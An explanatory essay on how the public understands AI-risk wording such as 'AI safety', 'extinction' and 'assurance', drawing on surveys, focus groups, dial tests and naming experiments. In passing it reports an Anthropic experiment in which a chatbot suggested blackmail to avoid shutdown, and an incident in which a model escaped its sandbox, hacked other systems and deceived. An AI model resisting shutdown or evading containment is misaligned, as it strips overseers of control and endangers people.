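In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Tens of thousands of people signed it. Readers might naturally have assumed that the signatories wanted a pause and feared for humanity's survival.

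Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec, two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), contacted the letter's first hundred signatories, according to MIT News. They obtained interviews or questionnaires from 37 and summarised the results in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine. Many of the 37 neither expected nor advocated a pause, and many were not mainly concerned about existential risk. But all of them thought that companies were developing and releasing advanced AI in an inappropriate and potentially very dangerous way. Will Knight, who covered the findings for WIRED, wrote that "relatively few were actually worried about AI posing a looming threat to humanity", despite the letter's public reception.

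The signatories had several reasons for signing a letter they did not fully agree with. Some hoped to give cautious developers an excuse to slow down. Others wanted regulators to act faster, or wanted to correct a public debate that presented AI as either a threat to humanity or a miracle. All of them worried about how fast AI would displace workers. Many also talked about convincing falsehoods, people's tendency to bond with chatbots, and the power of a few large companies.

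Readers who took the letter as a call for a pause were right, because it explicitly asked for one, but they were wrong to assume that every signatory wanted what it asked for. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* concedes that not all of them agreed with it "a hundred percent". The CAIS statement attracted a broad group by leaving a lot unsaid, but people also signed the pause letter for their own reasons, even though it made a specific demand. Readers can learn from a clearly worded letter what it asks for, but not what each person meant by signing it.

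The 37 interviewees were early signatories, mostly experts, who were willing to talk, and nobody knows how well they represent the tens of thousands who signed later. They also spoke after the letter had become famous, when some may have wanted to distance themselves from how critics portrayed it. Struckman and Kupiec (2023) say in the full paper, *Why They're Worried*, that they wrote it for an MIT course, that it was not peer reviewed, and that all the interviewees approved how it presented them. Such approval guards against misquotation but also lets people soften what they said.

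The signatories' views are also closer to the letter than they first appear. The interviewees generally agreed on a break from the field's relentless pace. A fair summary of their views would have been "they want AI companies to slow down" rather than "they want to stop AI".

### Whether "AI safety" means stopping AI

People who hear "AI safety" as a call to stop AI development are right about some of those who work under that name. In October 2024, the activist group Stop AI planned to blockade the entrance to OpenAI's office with a sit-in and to return after each arrest until the authorities held its members in custody. PauseAI also campaigns for a halt.

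More established organisations also use the term for proposals to halt AI development. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* covers a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and describes the signatories as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter "about AI safety". It is understandable, then, that people outside the field use the phrase in the same way.

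Others who work on AI safety don't want a halt, or want one only in certain cases. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, from April 2026, reported that some groups wanted an immediate end to work on superintelligent AI, while others wanted people to realise that time to act might be running out. The table shows how much the demands and decisions in this debate differ.

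| Who | What they asked for or did | What it would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Stop AI | An end to the development of artificial general intelligence | That work, indefinitely |
| Signatories of the superintelligence statement | A prohibition until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it | Work on superintelligence |
| The 2023 pause letter | A six-month pause | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
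| OpenAI and Anthropic, 2026 | Temporary pauses of some training | Part of their own work |
| "Pacing the Frontier", 2026 | Being able to pace AI development | Nothing immediately |
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests of AI models | Nothing |

Even most demands for a halt are narrower than "stop AI". Someone could sign the superintelligence statement and still use chatbots every day, or even keep building them.

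The companies' own pauses make the "stop" reading more understandable. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused, for two weeks, the training that prepares its latest models for release. Later that month, Anthropic said it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Neither company was giving up on AI, but anyone who heard that a company had stopped training for safety reasons had correctly learned that safety sometimes requires stopping.

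That year, employees of the leading laboratories signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that was worded to avoid the association. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz supported it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and pointed out that it distinguished pacing from a pause, a slowdown or a shutdown. The letter also did not spell out the full scale of the existential threats. A researcher could therefore sign because she wanted the world to be ready to slow down, even if she thought it was too early to start. Mowshowitz complained that many opponents began by ignoring these distinctions, knowingly or not.

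The opponents' reading is partly defensible. Being able to slow AI down matters only if someone might one day do it, so a listener is right to hear a possible future slowdown in "pacing", though the letter does not demand a stop now.

"AI safety" has also become the name of a political side. The Inquirer reported that political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump call the AI safety community "doomers" and accuse it of holding back American progress. But Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who has criticised the company's safety practices, told the paper that many people in the movement risked being "too cozy with AI companies". Merve Hickok, who runs a nonprofit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, said policymakers now saw AI safety as something either to "lean into" or to push back against. A politician who hears the phrase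 as the name of a side may oppose a proposal because of who supports it, without asking whether it would work.

Speakers who want tests and standards but not a halt can say so. Kyle did this in Munich when he said that the institute's testing was not a barrier to market access or a "blocker to innovation". He must have thought some listeners would otherwise suspect that it was.

### How companies use "safety"

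AI companies have mostly treated safety as something to work on while they keep releasing products. De and colleagues examined 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, collected by July 2025. They searched each company's site for words such as "safety", "harm" and "trust", took the top 25 results, and removed anything irrelevant. They then analysed what the companies discussed as safety and how they presented it.

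The companies named a wide range of dangers, from biased answers and user misuse to bioweapons and AI systems that deceive their makers. They described safety as a continuing cycle of testing, releasing, monitoring and correcting, which nobody could complete before release. They divided responsibility among themselves, users, governments and civil society, but did not make clear who would be responsible for actual harm. Anthropic wanted regulation to be as "surgical" as possible, and Google urged governments to be cautious about changing who is legally liable for AI's mistakes.

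This fits badly with Vance's suspicion that incumbents are the ones demanding the most aggressive regulation. He could still be right about their motives, because companies can gain from light regulation modelled on what they already do. Anthropic had worried about the association that Vance later used, warning that one of the worst outcomes for preventing catastrophes would be for people to link necessary regulation with burdensome or illogical rules.

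De and colleagues say openly that they interpret the documents critically. Their idea of safety includes inclusion, equal access and accountability, so a company that wrote only about preventing accidents would not have met their standard. They also included documents that dealt with related ideas but never used the word "safety", so their findings are as much about corporate responsibility in general as about that word. Because they studied what companies published, they could not find out whether any customers had come to think of safety as the companies do. Their collection ended a year before the 2026 pauses. A company that halts its own training is still managing risk as it goes, but it has admitted that the next step may have to wait.

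### Extinction warnings outside the laboratories

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a post accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team working on making AI systems behave as intended, publicly backed him. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 percent.

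Hubinger's phrase "kill all humans" can't be read as a warning about job loss, and nobody in the dispute over his post seems to have misunderstood it. They disagreed about why an employee of an AI company would say it. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many took the post as either a terrible public relations blunder or calculated "fear marketing" shortly before Anthropic sold shares to the public.

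Axios also thought that people inside and outside the laboratories understood the number differently. Researchers can use a 10 percent "p(doom)", or probability of catastrophe, as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. People outside compare it with the risks of planes, drugs and nuclear reactors, where almost nobody would tolerate it, so they hear "a safety alarm, rather than a probabilistic thought experiment".

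The outsiders may not be the ones who misunderstand. A researcher may be ready to revise her 10 percent estimate next month, but if it is honest, people are right to compare it with other risks to their lives. Hubinger said he was serious. A listener could reasonably give his number less weight because, unlike estimates for aircraft, it isn't supported by a record of past cases, but she would be wrong to assume he didn't mean it.

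Readers are more likely to be confused about which outcome each number refers to. Alongside Hubinger's figure, Axios gave Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes human extinction, and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly". Hinton and Hubinger were talking about everyone dying. Things could go really badly with most people still alive, so Amodei's higher number does not show that he is more worried about extinction than Hinton is. Readers can easily miss this difference when they see the three figures together, especially if all three are described as the chance of "doom".

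Axios reported that Coxon's post had over 110 million views, but a view means only that the post appeared on someone's screen. The article quotes researchers and politicians but no ordinary readers, so its account of how people hear the warnings is a journalist's judgement. That judgement may well be right, but it can't be used to estimate how many people heard the warnings as an alarm and how many as marketing. The reaction is also hard to attribute to the wording, because Americans were already turning against AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres, and AI systems had become much more capable in the year before the posts.

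The Inquirer reports that Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, published one about an experiment in which an Anthropic chatbot suggested it could resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. The video flopped. Spartz then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", because of a detail he had found deep in Anthropic's paper, and the video went on to reach 10 million views. The new word may well have helped, but YouTube might also have started recommending the video for some other reason. To find out, Spartz would have had to show the two titles to similar groups of people at the same time, and even then he would have learned only which one they clicked on.

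## What people say in open answers, interviews and focus groups

Letting people talk about a phrase can show what they take it to mean. Since 2021, several organisations have done this for AI by asking people to explain their survey answers, interviewing them individually or holding focus groups. Most of these organisations mainly wanted to learn how to persuade or reassure people, but the answers also show that some people understand phrases in ways few specialists would have predicted.

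### Reasons for disagreeing with the CAIS statement

In August 2023, Rethink Priorities published what is probably the closest look at how people read the CAIS statement. It recruited 1,101 American adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They said whether they agreed with the statement and briefly explained why. Of the participants, 342 disagreed, and two researchers sorted their explanations into themes. One explanation could count towards several themes.

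| Theme | Share of those who disagreed | From one of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% | "It's not nuclear war bad" |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23.4% | "The risk of extinction from A.I. is overblown" |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% | "It is unlikely to happen anytime soon" |
| AI will stay under our control | 8.8% | "AI will always rely on humans" |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% | "I think AI technology should be embraced" |
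| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% | "I don't think that AI can have consciousness" |
| The idea is science fiction | 2.9% | "these people watch a little too many sci fi movies" |

About 123 people, roughly one in nine participants, mentioned other priorities. In an earlier, larger survey by the same organisation, most Americans agreed with the statement.

The people who disagreed were fairly young, with a median age of 30. The younger half were more likely than the older half to mention other priorities (43.3 percent compared with 27.8 percent), perhaps because many of those answers were about climate change. Rethink Priorities found this difference while exploring the data and recommends checking it in a larger sample.

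The CAIS statement gives no date, but many respondents assumed one. One wrote that there was "no imminent threat of mass extinction". Another thought the danger was a long way off because Apple's Siri couldn't reliably take down text messages. Someone who expected the danger in 30 years could agree with both and still have signed the statement. Rethink Priorities thought it striking that so many people treated AI's weakness at the time as a sufficient reason not to worry yet, without saying why nobody needed to prepare. Fewer people might give that reason now that AI systems are far more capable than in 2023.

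### What respondents took "alongside" to mean

Many people who put other priorities first objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, but they understood "alongside" in different ways. Some took it to mean that the dangers are equally bad. One thought it unfair to put AI "on the same scale of negativity as large world crises", and another was "Not sure the risks are all equivalent". Others took it as a claim about how much attention each danger should get. One of them thought AI might become dangerous in the far future but called it an exaggeration to say people should focus on it as much as on nuclear war. Another respondent seems to have disliked the comparison itself, finding it "a little extreme to compare AI to nuclear war".

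The signatories may not have meant any of this, because "alongside" can mean only that AI belongs on the same list. One respondent wrote that AI's risks were worth considering, "but not to that extreme", and may have disagreed with the signatories about little more than the meaning of "alongside". People who thought the statement only put AI somewhere on the list didn't have this reason to object, so most of them probably agreed with it.

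One respondent somewhat disagreed because, as long as there was regulation, AI "does not need to be extinct". This person seems to have thought that AI itself might go extinct, perhaps because people would get rid of it. A hurried reader could misread "extinction from AI" as "extinction of AI", though the answer may also just be clumsily worded. Rethink Priorities listed it among the answers about control, which fits the mention of regulation but hides the apparent misreading. A researcher listing possible readings in advance would probably have left this one out.

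### Why the study could miss people who thought of jobs

None of the answers that Rethink Priorities quoted is about losing jobs, but that reading may not be rare. A designer who fears for her job may well have agreed with the statement, and her explanation would then be among the 759 that Rethink Priorities did not code.

Rethink Priorities left out the people who agreed because their comments seemed less informative. One wrote, "It has a lot of risk potential, so it should be taken seriously." Either the designer or someone who thought everyone might die could have written that. Coding the omitted answers would therefore help only where people named the harm they had in mind.

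No published study seems to have counted how many people take "extinction" in the CAIS statement to mean job loss. The misreading is plausible, since people readily think of jobs when they think of AI. *Americans on AI, in their own words* (Slingshot Strategies, 2026) reports spoken answers from 1,087 American adults who were asked how they felt about AI. Job loss was among the most common worries, along with a lack of regulation and the spread of fakes and misinformation. But people can worry about their jobs and still know what "human extinction" means, so these answers don't show how many people misread the statement.

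### Dial tests before and after the Hugging Face story

Rethink Priorities' respondents read one sentence, while Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how people responded to a longer argument about AI risk. Engagious, an opinion-research firm, held the tests in focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July and on 13 and 20 August 2026. In a dial test, participants register their approval moment by moment while they hear a script.

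Engagious planned to start with problems that people already worried about, use the credibility this gained to introduce catastrophic risks, and then turn to regulation. It tested six proposals:

- The US Department of Energy tests AI systems for risks.
- AI laboratories have to report worrying incidents.
- Companies need a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis.
- The United States tightens its export controls on AI chips.
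- States can pass AI safety laws if Congress does nothing.
- Citizens get more say over data centres.

In July, participants supported these proposals whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. A woman could want companies to have a kill switch because she disliked what chatbots were doing to her children, without thinking that AI would ever threaten humanity. Her support for the policy would not show whether she had understood or believed the warning.

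The July script was less successful at making catastrophe seem plausible. It told participants to worry because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had issued warnings. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not, a difference Engagious doesn't explain. In Slingshot Strategies' survey, several people pointed out unprompted that Musk was warning about AI while building it, and a majority did not trust him to manage the risks. That might explain why some participants doubted the executives, but not why conservatives doubted them more.

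In August, Engagious dropped the three executives and instead told participants about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An OpenAI model had escaped its "sandbox" (the closed environment meant to contain it), hacked others and used deception. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. According to Engagious, the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" because what had sounded like conjecture in July had now happened.

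This explanation is plausible. How convincing an executive's warning is depends on how much people trust the executive, but they can believe that a break-in happened without trusting anyone's forecast. The story also shows how AI might get out of control, which the word "extinction" does not. But nobody died in the break-in, and listeners still have to work out how a system that breaks into a company's computers could lead to a catastrophe for humanity. Some participants may have ended up more worried about hackers than about extinction.

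It is also hard to know how much of the improvement came from the story, because Engagious changed the script in other ways. It acknowledged that AI risk sounded like science fiction and Hollywood. It also replaced the claim that AI was making people dumber, which AI users did not think was true of themselves, with the claim that AI was dehumanising, which scored much better.

### Specific rules and "more regulation"

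Conservatives in both rounds preferred specific rules to "more regulation", which Engagious puts down to their mistrust of bureaucracy. "More regulation" covers many possible rules without specifying what anyone would have to do, so someone who expects officials to write foolish rules has good reason to dislike it. With "Companies must be able to turn off their AI in a crisis", that person knows what the rule is. They can support it while opposing most of the other rules they can imagine, so their two answers are consistent.

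Conservatives accepted government regulation only grudgingly, even after hearing about present problems and future risks. Some conservative men worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States restrained itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Liberals liked the specific proposals too, but some expected companies to ignore the rules or the government to enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

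Engagious wanted to find a case for safety rules that would appeal to both sides, and it mainly concludes that it did. It doesn't report how many people took part, what they scored, who paid for the work or the full wording of the scripts. Readers can't tell whether "sizable" means most participants changed their minds or a few turned their dials a little further.

Engagious also tested a script in favour of rapid AI progress. Participants did not believe many of its claims about health, food production and the economy. The case for AI may be weak, or Engagious may have written a weak version of it. The findings are stronger evidence that some conservatives can find catastrophic risk plausible than that the pro-safety script would win a debate.

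### How people picture AI

How people picture AI affects what they can imagine it doing. The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to communicate about social issues, has studied this picture in two projects. *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues, 2021) analysed 25 two-hour interviews with members of the American public. Interviewees used "AI" for almost any impressive new technology, including Fitbits and glucose monitors, and often overlooked older uses such as Google's search engine.

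The interviewees also tended to think of AI as a replacement for human beings. They thought first of devices that act as personal assistants, but because they assumed technology always improves, some reasoned that machines would eventually surpass people and perhaps take over the world. They saw both job loss and an AI takeover as AI replacing people. This resembles Grace's argument that unemployment and extinction from AI are often the same problem. The finding also suggests how someone could hear "extinction from AI" and think of work, though Conklin and colleagues asked about policing, child welfare and health care, not about that phrase.

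Whether people thought AI could replace them depended on what they meant by intelligence. They considered AI naturally superior when they thought of intelligence as storing and retrieving information, but considered human beings irreplaceable when they thought of it as creativity and feeling. One participant said that robots caring for children or the sick seemed as unrealistic as "a dress made of water". Some of Rethink Priorities' respondents reasoned similarly about extinction. One thought AI was unlikely to have a reason to take over because it doesn't experience emotion.

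The interviewees blamed harm from AI on glitches or people with bad intentions, and rarely on how companies had designed the system. Someone who thinks this way could easily take "AI safety" to mean fixing faults and catching criminals. But Conklin and colleagues did not test the phrase. They also published their findings more than a year before ChatGPT came out, and many people have since formed a picture of AI by using it.

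### Reassurance from "AI isn't conscious"

The FrameWorks Institute later tested ways of changing these ideas. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) recommends defining AI as a computer program that finds patterns in large amounts of data, and adding that it "isn't aware or conscious like humans are". In focus groups and interviews, some people began by arguing that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. When they heard that it isn't conscious, they seemed reassured and started to talk about AI as a technology that humans can control.

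This accurate statement can leave people with a doubtful belief. A participant who concluded that AI could not take over because it wasn't conscious had understood the statement but drawn a bad inference from it. Even if no AI system is conscious, that doesn't mean people can control all of them. Software that feels nothing can still copy itself, break into computers or work towards a goal its developers did not intend.

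The FrameWorks Institute counts the calmer mood as a success because it wants the public to think about how AI can repeat society's biases and harm poor and minority communities. It describes fears of takeover as a distraction from what people can change. Engagious wanted participants to take some of the same fears seriously, so the two organisations could disagree about whether a sentence that made a group less afraid of AI had worked. The FrameWorks Institute does see one drawback, which is that hearing that AI isn't like a human may strengthen people's belief that it is objective and makes no errors.

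The project was much larger than the 2021 study. Between 2022 and 2024, FrameWorks Institute researchers held 100 short interviews and six focus groups of six people each. They also ran a pilot survey of 250 people and experiments, mostly about bias, with 7,867. Most of the evidence that fears of takeover subsided comes from the interviews and focus groups, where participants talked to a researcher who had just shown them the reassuring sentence. Some may have been polite, or taken the sentence as a hint about what the researcher wanted to discuss.

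The pilot survey offers some further support. Each person rated nine statements about AI, read one of five definitions and rated the statements again. Afterwards, 21 percent said their understanding of AI had changed, and the two most effective definitions made people focus less on AI as sentient or conscious. The FrameWorks Institute concluded that just seeing a definition improved understanding. But everyone saw a definition, so it is unclear how much answers would have changed just from repeating the questions.

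### What British participants heard in "AI assurance"

The British government has studied how people understand the technical language of AI safety. *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024) reports on online focus groups that the research firm Thinks Insight & Strategy held with 35 people for a unit in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Each person attended two 90-minute sessions a week apart. "AI assurance" means measuring and evaluating whether AI systems are trustworthy, and communicating the results.

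None of the participants had heard the term, but they quickly got the general idea by thinking of car safety tests and the bodies that inspect British schools or regulate financial firms. The researchers then tested more specific terms and judged how reassuring participants found each one.

| Term | What participants made of it | How reassuring |
|---|---|---|
| Safety testing | Practical protection, such as seat belts and airbags | High |
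| Performance testing | Something companies do to improve their products | Medium |
| Formal verification | An official check, but unclear what kind | Low |
| Validation | An official and independent check | High |
| Impact assessment | A check of how well the AI works | Medium |
| Discrimination | Clear in general, less so for AI | Low |
| Legally compliant | The AI has passed a check against the law | High |
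| Compliance audit | Vague, and mostly jargon | Low |

Several of these readings differ from what specialists mean. To a computer scientist, "formal verification" usually means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, but participants took "formal" to mean official. An impact assessment is meant to examine a system's effects on people, but participants thought it measured whether the system worked. Many took "governance" to mean legislation, when the researchers meant how a company supervises itself. Someone who makes this mistake could hear that an AI company has strong governance and believe the law is keeping it in check.

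People did not always find a term reassuring when they understood it. They all knew what discrimination was, but most doubted that anyone could check an AI system for it when society had not dealt with its own prejudices. "Validation" reassured people even when they knew little about what it involved. One woman asked what type of validation it was and who the relevant authorities were. Thinks Insight & Strategy attributes part of the term's appeal to the accompanying explanation, which mentioned an independent check. "Performance testing" might have appealed to people more with the same explanation.

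The researchers' examples also influenced the answers. In the second session they discussed safety testing for driverless cars, which probably explains why someone mentioned airbags. People who heard about safety testing for a chatbot might have thought of something else. Participants also did not always trust what they understood. Many said that a passed safety test would not be enough to get them into a driverless car, and that they would wait until other people were using them.

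### From the range of readings to their frequency

One person's clear answer shows that an interpretation exists, but not whether one listener in ten or one in a thousand shares it. With 35 participants, researchers could easily miss an interpretation that millions of people share, or hear an unusual one twice by chance. Participants in a group also hear one another, so one confident person can give five others the same idea.

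Slingshot Strategies promotes its recorded answers as combining the depth of a focus group with the statistical strength of a poll. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance, but it doesn't stop people from leaving things out. Two studies by Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, illustrate this. For *What 81,000 people want from AI*, a version of Claude interviewed 80,508 Claude users in December 2025, and other Claude-based software sorted the answers. Jobs and the economy came up as a concern in 22.3 percent of the interviews. At about the same time, Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans using a list of 20 possible harms, and 64 percent said they were at least somewhat worried about job loss.

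The two groups differed, since the interviews covered 159 countries and included only Claude users. Yet even among Americans who used AI at work every day, 54 percent picked job loss from the list. Much of the gap probably arises because people recognise worries on a list that they wouldn't mention unprompted. For the same reason, Rethink Priorities' figure of 23.4 percent for "not extinction" doesn't mean that the other 76.6 percent of those who disagreed thought AI could cause extinction. Many of them may have thought it couldn't, but considered this too obvious to mention.

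What people mention also depends on what they have just heard. Only 2.9 percent of the coded answers in 2023 mentioned science fiction. In the August dial tests, participants mentioned *Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and several other films and programmes, but Engagious notes that they had just heard about Hollywood in its script.

Slingshot Strategies also found that people's views on AI in war depended on what the question described. Most people opposed using AI in war when the question described Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Support was the most common answer when the question said that AI had helped the military identify over 2,000 targets in Iran. Slingshot Strategies thinks this is because people respond differently to abstract and specific questions. But one question mentioned spying on Americans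 and the other a military achievement, which could explain the difference just as well.

People may also not know why they gave an answer. Rethink Priorities warns that its respondents' explanations may be rationalisations they came up with after reacting to the statement. For example, a man who finds the idea of dangerous AI silly may write that climate change is more urgent, because that sounds like a better reason. If someone convinced him that the world could deal with both problems, he would probably still disagree with the statement. But an explanation can show how someone read a sentence even if it gives the wrong motive. The respondent who wrote that AI did not need to be extinct may have disagreed for some other reason, but seems to have misread the statement.

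## Experiments that change the name or description

People may be wrong about why they dislike a phrase. Researchers can avoid relying on their explanations by randomly assigning people different wordings and comparing their answers. With enough people, the groups have much the same mix of ages, politics and moods, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the wording.

Researchers can change a single word, rewrite a sentence, or compare messages about different kinds of harm, as *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) does. The more they change at once, the harder it is to tell which change affected the results.

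### Two descriptions of work on AI risk

In 2024, Rethink Priorities ran three pilot studies on the vocabulary of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the best ways of helping others. In the first, about 1,400 US adults read short descriptions of eight causes without seeing the causes' names. Each cause had a "moderate" and a "controversial" description, and chance decided which one a person saw, so about 700 people read each. These were the two for AI risk:

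- **Moderate:** "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation."
- **Controversial:** Working to prevent possible threats from advanced AI, "which could threaten the extinction of humanity".

Participants rated how much they liked or disliked a movement that promotes giving resources to the cause, on a seven-point scale.

Respondents generally liked the controversial descriptions less, but the gap varied widely by cause. Rethink Priorities reports large gaps for digital sentience (the welfare of AI systems that may be conscious) and factory farming, and no apparent gap for climate change and pandemic preparedness. It puts AI risk in neither group, so the extinction wording probably made respondents like the description only modestly less.

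Even a large gap would not show that people dislike the word "extinction", because the two descriptions differ in at least three other ways. The moderate one has a positive goal, making AI safe, while the controversial one is about preventing threats. Only the moderate one describes how the work gets done. It also mentions regulation, which could attract some people and put off others, whatever they think about extinction. For example, someone who wants strict rules for AI companies could prefer the moderate description even if she thinks extinction is likely.

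The pandemic descriptions suggest that mentioning humanity's destruction doesn't always put people off. The controversial one warned of man-made illnesses that "could threaten the destruction of humanity", and people liked it about as much as one on strengthening health systems. Rethink Priorities suspects that such a warning sounded less alarmist soon after Covid-19. If so, the same words could become more acceptable for AI after a serious accident. But the descriptions also differed in other ways, so people may have disliked "destruction" but liked something else enough to make up for it.

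A better test of "extinction" would keep the controversial sentence and change only its ending. Some people would read that the threats could cause "the extinction of humanity", and others that they could cause "the deaths of everyone on Earth". Since both groups would read about threats and not regulation, any difference in their responses would have to come from the ending. Rethink Priorities says it would need larger studies with more descriptions to find out whether people dislike references to extinction.

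The rating also doesn't show what people took "extinction" to mean. The designer who fears for her trade could give the same high score as someone who fears that all humans will die.

### One description under two names

In the second pilot, about 2,100 US adults rated ideas linked to effective altruism. Of these, 690 saw only the ideas' names, such as "existential risk reduction", 696 saw only descriptions, and 710 saw both.

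Most ideas scored lower when people saw only the name. Rethink Priorities attributes this mainly to neutral answers, probably because people couldn't tell what some of the names meant. "Effective giving" and "high impact giving" did well without explanation, perhaps because their meaning is easier to guess or they sound pleasant. Testing a name alone may therefore measure how many people recognise it. A middling score for "existential security" could come from people who would support the work if they knew what it was.

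The most useful comparison for AI risk is between two names that shared one description. Under both "existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction", people read about a field that tries to reduce risks from pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technologies that endanger civilisation. Each person who saw names with descriptions saw this description under at most one of the two names, chosen at random, so nobody could notice that both names had the same text.

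This is a cleaner test than the AI risk pair because only the name differs. The shared description narrows what either name can mean, so if people like the field more under one name, the reason is probably how the names sound or what they bring to mind. For example, "existential" might sound pompous or remind someone of French philosophy.

Comparing this result with ratings of the names alone would show whether explaining a name helps. Suppose people rated "global catastrophic risk reduction" half a point higher than "existential risk reduction" when they saw only the names, but the gap disappeared when both came with the description. Much of the original gap would then have come from people not knowing what "existential" meant, and a speaker could fix the problem by explaining the word. If the gap stayed at half a point, an explanation would not help, and the speaker would do better to change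 the name.

Rethink Priorities reports that "global catastrophic risk reduction" was relatively popular as a name, as a description and as both together. Without a description, the name came just below the two giving terms. In its discussion, Rethink Priorities doesn't claim a reliable difference between that name and "existential risk reduction", but the pilot was too small to rule one out. At most about 355 people could have seen the description under each name, and fewer actually did, because people who read descriptions rated only five ideas each. If individual ratings typically differed from the average by about 1.5 points, even groups of 355 would leave an uncertainty of more than a fifth of a point either way.

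The shared description also makes the two fields sound more alike than specialists consider them. A catastrophe can endanger civilisation without killing everyone or permanently ruining humanity's prospects, so the description fits "global catastrophic risk" better. The names can still be compared, but people who liked "existential risk reduction" under this description had not necessarily understood the stronger claim that specialists make with the word "existential".

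### "AI safety" among other causes in Britain

In the third pilot, about 1,200 UK adults rated seven causes and ideas from 1 ("dislike a great deal") to 7 ("like a great deal"). David Moss, who manages the team behind the pilots, gave several of the average ratings in a reply to a reader. *Would UK respondents like "effective altruism" or "Global catastrophic risk reduction" more?*, a page on a prediction market, lists the descriptions that participants read. Forecasters on that market got most of the pilots' results wrong.

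| Name | What the description emphasised | Average rating | Estimated share who would rate "AI safety" higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Making advanced AI safe through research and regulation | 6.00 | |
| Global catastrophic risk reduction | Pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and dangerous technology | 5.95 | about 51% |
| Effective giving | Using evidence to choose where to donate | 5.65 | 61% |
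| Longtermism | Influencing a future that may be thousands of years away | 4.75 | about 78% |

Participants gave "AI safety" a favorable score, but they were rating the name together with a description. The description was the moderate one from the American pilot, word for word, and it says that AI safety means ensuring AI is safe. That goal is hard to dislike, which may have raised the score.

The description also removed much of the ambiguity in "AI safety". It mentions research and regulation, so participants had little reason to think of a ban. The average therefore can't show whether people who hear "AI safety" on its own think of a technical field or a campaign to stop AI. But the description doesn't specify which harms the work is meant to prevent, so the father who wants content rules and the researcher who fears a takeover could both give it a 7.

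Each person rated all seven items. This within-subjects design needs fewer participants because it compares each person's ratings with their other ratings. But Moss pointed out that people may judge the items against one another. Someone who has just read about preparing for pandemics may find longtermism less urgent than if she had seen it alone, as on a leaflet. Moss recommended a between-subjects design for estimating how many people a name would attract in practice.

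Participants also chose "AI safety" and "global catastrophic risk reduction" at similar rates when asked which topic they most wanted to learn about. Pandemic preparedness did poorly on that question even though people liked it, possibly because they felt they had heard enough about pandemics. This matters when choosing a title for a public lecture, because a rating of how much people like a topic doesn't show whether they want to learn about it.

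According to Manifund's *Experiments to test EA longtermist framings and branding*, the team planned to collect people's impressions of the terms and look for "systematic misunderstandings". Moss reported in March 2025 that a write-up of the open answers was still a draft and that the team had planned further studies comparing effective altruism with AI safety. The open answers could explain what the 6.00 means better than another set of ratings could.

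### Verbs that make AI sound human

Short descriptions of AI often use verbs that normally apply to people, such as "thinks", "decides" or "hallucinates". Critics complain that this makes readers overestimate AI systems. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such language changes readers' views.

Between January and May 2026, the researchers collected 900 responses from English speakers in the United States, recruited through Prolific. Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. Some read about large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and others about recommendation systems, which pick films or products for people.

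The researchers edited each set of excerpts into two versions with the same substance. For example, one version states that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Recommendation systems are "smart engines" in one version and "complex sets of algorithms" in the other. A fifth group read a "Doomsday" set of unedited excerpts that warned of catastrophic risks and compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons.

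The researchers excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine reading questions right. That left 815 responses, 718 from the four main groups and 97 from the Doomsday group. They compared the responses on 13 measures, including who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control, whether AI could replace doctors and teachers, and whether AI is good for society.

They analysed the results with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A Bayes factor of 10 in favour of an effect means the results were ten times as probable if there was an effect as if there was none. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this method can provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small, rather than only failing to find one.

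With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect of human-like language on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. Even rankings of responsibility barely differed, which is a little surprising because the edited texts on recommendation systems stressed that companies use the systems to influence what people buy, while the human-like version attributed that influence to the systems themselves. The results for language models alone were less certain. The evidence favoured no effect on seven measures, weakly favoured an effect on one, and was inconclusive on five, including the one on losing control.

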